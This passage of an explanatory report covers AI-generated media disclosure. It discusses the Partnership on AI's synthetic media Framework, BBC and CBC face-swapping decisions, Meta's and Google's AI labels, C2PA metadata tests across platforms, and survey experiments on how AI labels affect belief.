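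The Framework leaves room for both decisions, which has some merit. The BBC's producers had time to plan, a specialist company and many people to anonymize, while the CBC team had one man and software it did not understand. Leibowicz and Cardona compare the collected cases to case law that other organizations can consult when they face something similar, although PAI does not rule on who was right, as a judge would. An editor with an anonymous source would still learn from reading these two cases.

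The Framework had very little influence on either broadcaster's decision. CBC says its own standards were stricter and already contained every principle it applied. The guidance is probably more useful to a small production company without a standards office, because it would at least prompt the company to get consent and tell viewers about the synthetic media.

Both broadcasters also asked PAI for help with issues they had found difficult. The BBC asked whether an organization that both creates and distributes synthetic media has extra duties, and CBC wanted advice on the bias that an invented face can create even when it is labeled. In 2024, Leibowicz and Cardona proposed their own improvements, including a clearer threshold for when media is synthetic enough to need a label. PAI had planned to review the Framework every year, but the version on its website has the same 20 practices as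 the original.

### The broadcasters' rules since 2025

The BBC still allows face swapping. Rhodri Talfan Davies, a BBC director, has said the BBC will label AI wherever audiences might otherwise feel misled, and gave face swapping to protect contributors as an example, according to the trade site IBC. In January 2025 the BBC published AI guidance for program makers that would bar generative AI from factual research and news stories, according to Broadcast, a British trade magazine. Broadcast also reported that under new editorial guidelines from September 2025, the BBC must not "knowingly and materially mislead audiences" through AI and must make any use of AI clear to them.

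CBC has become, if anything, more cautious. Its AI adviser told Patterson and Tailleur, in *AI in Canadian newsrooms*, that AI-generated content now needs full disclosure and advance approval from the standards office. On November 25, 2025, Fenlon published new guidelines built around the idea that AI is "a tool, never the creator". According to World Press Freedom Canada's *Media Leaders Convene Canadian AI Journalism Alliance* (2025), they promise that the public will never have to wonder whether something from CBC is real. That summary does not mention confidential sources, but it is hard to see how an invented face could meet the promise. A few months later, CBC News's chief of staff, Kenny Yum, wrote in *Truth and Trust* (2026) that using generative AI for anything the public sees or hears is a great risk to trust.

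CBC has been more willing to experiment with provenance. The Framework encourages news organizations to build systems for recording it, and CBC is testing Content Credentials. These are signed records attached to a file that follow an open standard called C2PA. CBC has published its first photographs with links to such records, but the work is slow, Marcos Armstrong of CBC told photo specialists in a talk (Armstrong, 2025, in *Building Trust in the AI Era*). The networks that deliver images to readers often remove the records, especially when they resize a picture. In some tests, edits made with Adobe's AI tool appeared only as "Other edits", so a reader would not know that AI had been involved.

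### Advice on choosing AI tools

Most newsrooms will never use face-swapping, but many are deciding whether to buy software that transcribes interviews or drafts headlines. PAI has worked on newsrooms' use of such tools since 2021, separately from its synthetic media work, with a grant from the Knight Foundation, which funds journalism. The main result is PAI's *AI Adoption for Newsrooms*, a ten-step guide published in November 2023.

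PAI had put out a draft for public comment in August 2023. The draft took newsrooms through buying and adopting a tool, and PAI had small local newsrooms particularly in mind. It set out to answer four questions, listed in the Partnership on AI's *PAI Seeks Public Comment on the AI Procurement Guidebook for Newsrooms*:

- Should the newsroom use AI tools at all?
- What should it use them for?
- Which tools should it choose?
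- How can it adopt tools that help the business and are also responsible and ethical?

The order is sensible, because a newsroom that starts by picking a product may never ask whether it needed one. CBC's experience suggests also asking any seller what happens to the material journalists upload. Patterson and Tailleur found that reporters at The Globe and Mail kept confidential material out of a popular transcription service because of this concern.

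PAI has not shown how many newsrooms use the guide or whether it has changed what they buy, and the guide is the newest item on its local news page. Newsrooms clearly need something like it. Patterson and Tailleur interviewed the heads of 12 Canadian news organizations and found that the large ones had AI policies, while many small ones had no time to write them. The editor of Cabin Radio, in Yellowknife, said he was too busy running the station. An editor like him may not have time for a ten-step process, even if someone else has written it.

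## Platform labels for AI-generated content and tests of their effects

A broadcaster that swaps a face can tell its viewers what it changed, but a social media platform has to learn about any AI use from the uploaded file or from whoever posted it. Meta and Google, both supporters of PAI's Framework, each wrote a case study about this problem.

### Meta's "Made with AI" label

Meta's AI label grew out of a case about a video of President Biden. In May 2023, a Facebook user posted a clip of him exchanging "I Voted" stickers with his granddaughter, with one moment looped to make his behavior look inappropriate. Meta left the clip up, and the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about posts, agreed that it broke no rule because nobody had used AI to alter it. In February 2024, the board recommended that Meta label misleading AI-altered media instead of removing it, and that it apply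 the label to every identical copy, according to Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025).

That May, Meta began marking posts "Made with AI" on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It added the label when it detected a standard AI signal in an image file or when the person posting said they had used AI. The Biden clip would probably have escaped the new label too, since it had no AI signal to detect.

Photographers soon found Meta's AI label on pictures they had only retouched. Meta conceded that its labels "weren't matching what people expected", as quoted in Maginative's *Meta Changes AI Labels to Clear Up User Confusion*. Many of the people affected may not have known they had used AI. One platform reported this about its creators in the Partnership on AI's *10 Things You Should Know About Disclosing AI Content*, and one organization found that most AI edits on a platform were cosmetic or artistic.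 A platform that relies on people to declare their AI use will therefore miss some of it, even if everyone is honest.

Meta changed the label's wording to "AI info" to cover both generated and edited content, according to the Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*. The new label no longer implies that AI made the whole picture, but it is also less informative. Meta later stopped showing the label directly on posts that AI had only edited. As of April 2026, users had to open a menu to find it, according to Meta's help pages.

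Users rarely open these labels, so few see an explanation that requires a click. Over 29 days in October 2024, Instagram displayed "AI info" more than a trillion times, and users clicked or otherwise interacted with it about 60 million times, or roughly once in every 17,000 displays. The rate was about one in 15,000 on Facebook and about one in 300 on the much smaller Threads. Meta called this "notable user engagement". A display counts even if the user scrolls straight past, so the figures don't measure how many people noticed the label.

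In 2026 Meta announced penalties for users who don't label AI-generated content. On August 31, Instagram renamed its "AI creator" label "AI-generated profile" and said it would limit the reach of accounts that feature AI-generated people but don't use the label, according to TechRepublic's *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real* (2026). On December 2, Instagram and Facebook extended the penalty to individual posts. Creators must label realistic AI-generated images, video and audio. Meta will limit the reach of unlabeled posts it detects and stop recommending repeat offenders to new accounts. Minor edits and obviously unreal content are exempt, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*.

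The penalty gives creators a new reason to be honest, even though a label can reduce the attention their work gets. PPC Land, a marketing news site, cites an NYU Stern figure that AI labels cut the click-through rate on ads by 31.5%. But the penalty also makes mistakes more harmful. A photographer whose picture Meta wrongly flags may now lose much of their audience until they appeal, whereas in 2024 they would have got an embarrassing label. Instagram admits that its systems "may not always get this right", and Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, expects more false positives.

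### From a signal in a file to a label on a screen

An indirect disclosure in a file becomes a label on a screen in five steps:

1. **The tool leaves a signal.** Meta AI writes a tag into the picture's metadata, using a vocabulary from the IPTC, a standards body for news media. OpenAI and Google use the same vocabulary but put it inside a signed C2PA record. Google also embeds SynthID, an invisible watermark, in the image itself.
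2. **The file travels.** Metadata may disappear on the way, as CBC found when image networks resized its photographs.
3. **The platform looks for the signal.** It may read one kind and ignore another.
4. **The platform applies a rule.** It decides which signals call for a label.
5. **The platform chooses the words and where to put them.**

Suppose someone photographs the flood on your main street and uses an AI tool to remove a speck of dirt from the sky. The tool correctly records the edit. If the platform treats every AI signal alike, it labels the photograph "Made with AI", and you may doubt the flood is real and leave your car where it is. The platform has turned a record of one small edit into a statement about the whole picture, and better detection would make this mistake more common.

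The third step fails in the other direction, by leaving AI pictures unlabeled. In March 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested how platforms label the output of AI tools. The results, as IPTC describes them, depended on which company's tool had made the picture:

| Platform | Meta AI's metadata tag | OpenAI's C2PA record | Google's C2PA record |
|---|---|---|---|
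| LinkedIn | Not read | Read | Read |
| Pinterest | Read | Read | Not read |
| Instagram | Read for some images | Apparently not read | Apparently not read |

OpenAI and Google use different versions of C2PA, and Pinterest could handle only OpenAI's simpler one. IPTC recommends that every AI tool write both the plain tag and the C2PA record. IPTC has an interest in this, since both contain its vocabulary, but the table supports the advice. LinkedIn would have recognized Meta's pictures if they had also carried a C2PA record that it could read.

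Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required professional users of AI to disclose deepfakes and makers of new generative systems to mark their output so that software can recognize it. California's AI Transparency Act set the same date for large AI providers to mark their output. Starting January 1, 2027, California will also require large platforms to read such marks and show users what they contain.

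### Google's research and the unlabeled picture

Google's case study, from the last round PAI collected, drew on the company's own user research for YouTube, Search and Google Ads. Google recommends prominent labels when deceptive content could do serious harm. It found that in other cases a plain "AI or not" label can make people worse at judging what to trust, according to the Partnership on AI's *How Google's research informed its approach to direct disclosure*. Google wants people to be able to find out where a picture came from, how old it is and where else it has appeared, for example through its "About this image" feature.

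The Partnership on AI's *From Deepfakes to Disclosure* explains that two side effects shaped Google's decisions about how prominent a label should be. One is the liar's dividend, in which someone caught on a real recording can dismiss it as AI because fakes are common. The other is the implied authenticity effect, in which people who see labels on some pictures assume that the rest are real. This closely resembles the implied truth effect that fact-checkers' warnings can have.

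Drawing some conclusion from a missing label is reasonable. Suppose a share *a* of the realistic pictures in a feed are AI-generated, and the platform labels a fraction *c* of those and no real photographs. The chance that an unlabeled picture is AI-generated is then

a(1 − c) / (1 − ac).

If 30% of the pictures are AI-generated and the platform catches half of them, an unlabeled picture has about an 18% chance of being AI-generated, down from 30% for all pictures. A viewer who believes that the platform catches 90% would estimate that chance at only about 4%. Viewers can easily overestimate detection in this way, since the platforms in Indicator's test missed some companies' pictures entirely. A viewer can also mistake "not AI" for "true", and better detection would not correct that mistake.

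PAI's accounts of Google's research give no sample sizes or results, so outsiders can't tell how large these effects were. Google's practice is also slightly at odds with its advice. According to PPC Land, YouTube automatically adds an AI label when it detects SynthID or a C2PA signal, and the uploader can't adjust it. Since November 2025, people have been able to ask the Gemini app whether an image carries Google's watermark (Kohli and Richardson, 2025, *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*), though a negative answer doesn't rule out that the image was made with another company's AI.

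### What PAI recommends

The Partnership on AI (2024) released Meta's case study on November 19, 2024, along with four others and a set of policy recommendations. The first recommendation was to define which AI edits are "material", meaning that they change what a viewer would understand from the picture. Its *Towards Responsible AI Content* counts content about elections and current events as typically material, along with photorealistic content and edits that make people appear to do or say things they didn't. Color correction and noise removal usually aren't material. But changing a politician's skin color is also a color correction, and the Partnership accepts that a complete definition is probably impossible.

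In June 2025, Leibowicz and Cardona (2025), in *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media*, set out recommendations from all 18 supporters' cases. Those on labels ask companies to:

- offer details in layers, including who made the content, its source and the AI model used, while protecting privacy;
- use the same symbol on every platform, though each can design what appears after a click;
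- label high-risk content prominently and other content subtly;
- give the origin of authentic material as well as synthetic;
- agree across the industry on which edits are material;
- train moderators and ranking systems to weigh several signs of trustworthiness, not just the AI label.

The most direct way to counter the implied authenticity effect is to show where authentic material came from. If the flood photograph came with the date and the name of the camera's owner, viewers would have less need to guess what a missing AI label meant. This only works for files that have such a record and keep it. Meta's figures make layered labels harder to defend, because hardly anyone will click through to the second layer. Platform staff therefore have to decide which fact about a picture is most important and show it without a click.

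The Partnership on AI (PAI) still wants plain labels on political material. Its example is a South African party's AI-generated video of the national flag burning, which the party released without a label weeks before the 2024 election. The president called the video treasonous. PAI argues that a label could have reduced the backlash. It might have, but people who object to a party burning the flag in its advertising may object just as much if they know the video is AI-generated.

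Leibowicz and Cardona also ask companies to study regularly how people in different regions and groups understand disclosures, to test labels, watermarks and metadata on users, and to review their policies every quarter. They want companies to publish their AI policies and regular compliance reports, but they do not ask them to publish their user research findings. This is a serious omission, because platforms can run tests on real feeds that outsiders cannot repeat, and researchers who studied misinformation labels in 2021 faced the same lack of published findings.

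### Interviews with the people who make the rules

The case against "AI or not" also has support among people who write policy on synthetic media. For *Regulating Reality*, Leibowicz (2025) interviewed 23 of them for an hour each. Thirteen came from organizations that had taken part in the Deepfake Detection Challenge or the Framework: seven from industry, three from media and three from civil society. The other ten were policymakers, six in North America and four in Europe, who had not taken part in either. *Policy & Internet* published the study in 2026.

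Most interviewees thought the real problem was misrepresentation, which can happen without AI. One interviewee from the media pointed out that spaceships in a film deceive nobody. A policymaker said that asking whether something is synthetic forces people into "a false binary" when they should be asking whether to trust it. Many also expected that nearly all content would soon involve some AI, at which point an AI label would distinguish almost nothing.

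Interviewees suggested borrowing newsrooms' standards for which edits are material, and separating changes that people make from mechanical ones that happen as a file moves around the internet. They also suggested a "recipe" listing what went into a picture, AI or otherwise. Some recognized that audience research finds little demand for such detail. People want to know whether a picture is real, but the companies would prefer not to be responsible for telling them.

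Interviewees disagreed about voluntary rules like PAI's, and the split wasn't simply between industry and government. One participant in PAI's projects called such rules "an important first step" because they help organizations converge on practices that legislators can adopt later. But an industry participant who had worked on voluntary commitments said they were "not effective at motivating action of any kind". A policymaker called them "all bogus" and joked that companies send Valentine's cards to the US standards agency, NIST, because its guidance is voluntary. Many interviewees thought voluntary guidance could inform regulation but not replace it.

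Leibowicz had led both of the PAI projects she was studying, was still a full-time PAI employee and knew many of the interviewees professionally. She acknowledges that readers may suspect her of going easy on them or of promoting PAI. She responds that being close to the projects gave her more detail to examine and criticize, and that she brought in the policymakers to hear from people outside her circle. She did the research in her own time for a doctorate at Oxford, PAI had no editorial control, and the university's ethics committee approved her statement about her position.

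That is a reasonable defense of the findings about labels, where the policymakers' views matched those of PAI's partners. It is a weaker defense of the findings on whether PAI changes what companies do. The policymakers had not seen PAI's projects from the inside, and the people who had were those who chose to join. Neither group included anyone from Access Now, which had resigned over this question. The blunt remarks about voluntary commitments suggest that people spoke freely to her, but they are opinions, and the study did not check them against what any company did.

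### Experiments on AI labels

In *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, Höltervennhoff and colleagues (2025) tested how AI labels affect people's beliefs. Participants in five focus groups worried about how labeling would work in practice but expected it to help them avoid deception. The researchers then ran a preregistered survey experiment with more than 1,300 people in the United States and the EU, who judged true and false claims accompanied by either AI-generated or human-made images.

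As the focus groups had hoped, people found a false claim less credible when its AI-generated image was labeled. But they also became less inclined to believe true claims illustrated with labeled AI images. False claims with human-made images, which had no label, became more credible when labels were in use.

This is good evidence for PAI's view that people treat a technical label as a judgment about whether content is true. It is also a problem for any policy that only requires labels on AI content, including the legal duties now coming into force. Real footage with a false caption, such as three-year-old flood footage posted as today's, is among the most common kinds of visual misinformation, and an AI label elsewhere in the feed may make it more convincing.

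*Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, by Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), gives less support to PAI's preference for neutral description. Its two survey experiments, with 7,579 Americans in total, used misleading AI-generated images. Some labels explained how the image was made, and others warned that it could mislead. Every label tested reduced belief in the post's claim, but labels stating only that AI had generated the image made little difference to whether people said they would engage with the post.

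A platform that wants to slow the spread of a misleading picture may therefore have to warn people that it is misleading. PAI has been reluctant to support such warnings because it doesn't want a few companies deciding what is true for everyone. The platform would also still need fact-checkers, because no signal in the file can establish that a picture is misleading. Neither experiment tested the fuller account of a picture's origin that PAI recommends, and both relied on survey answers. A platform could test that account on a real feed by showing it to some users without requiring a click, and comparing what they share with what other users share.
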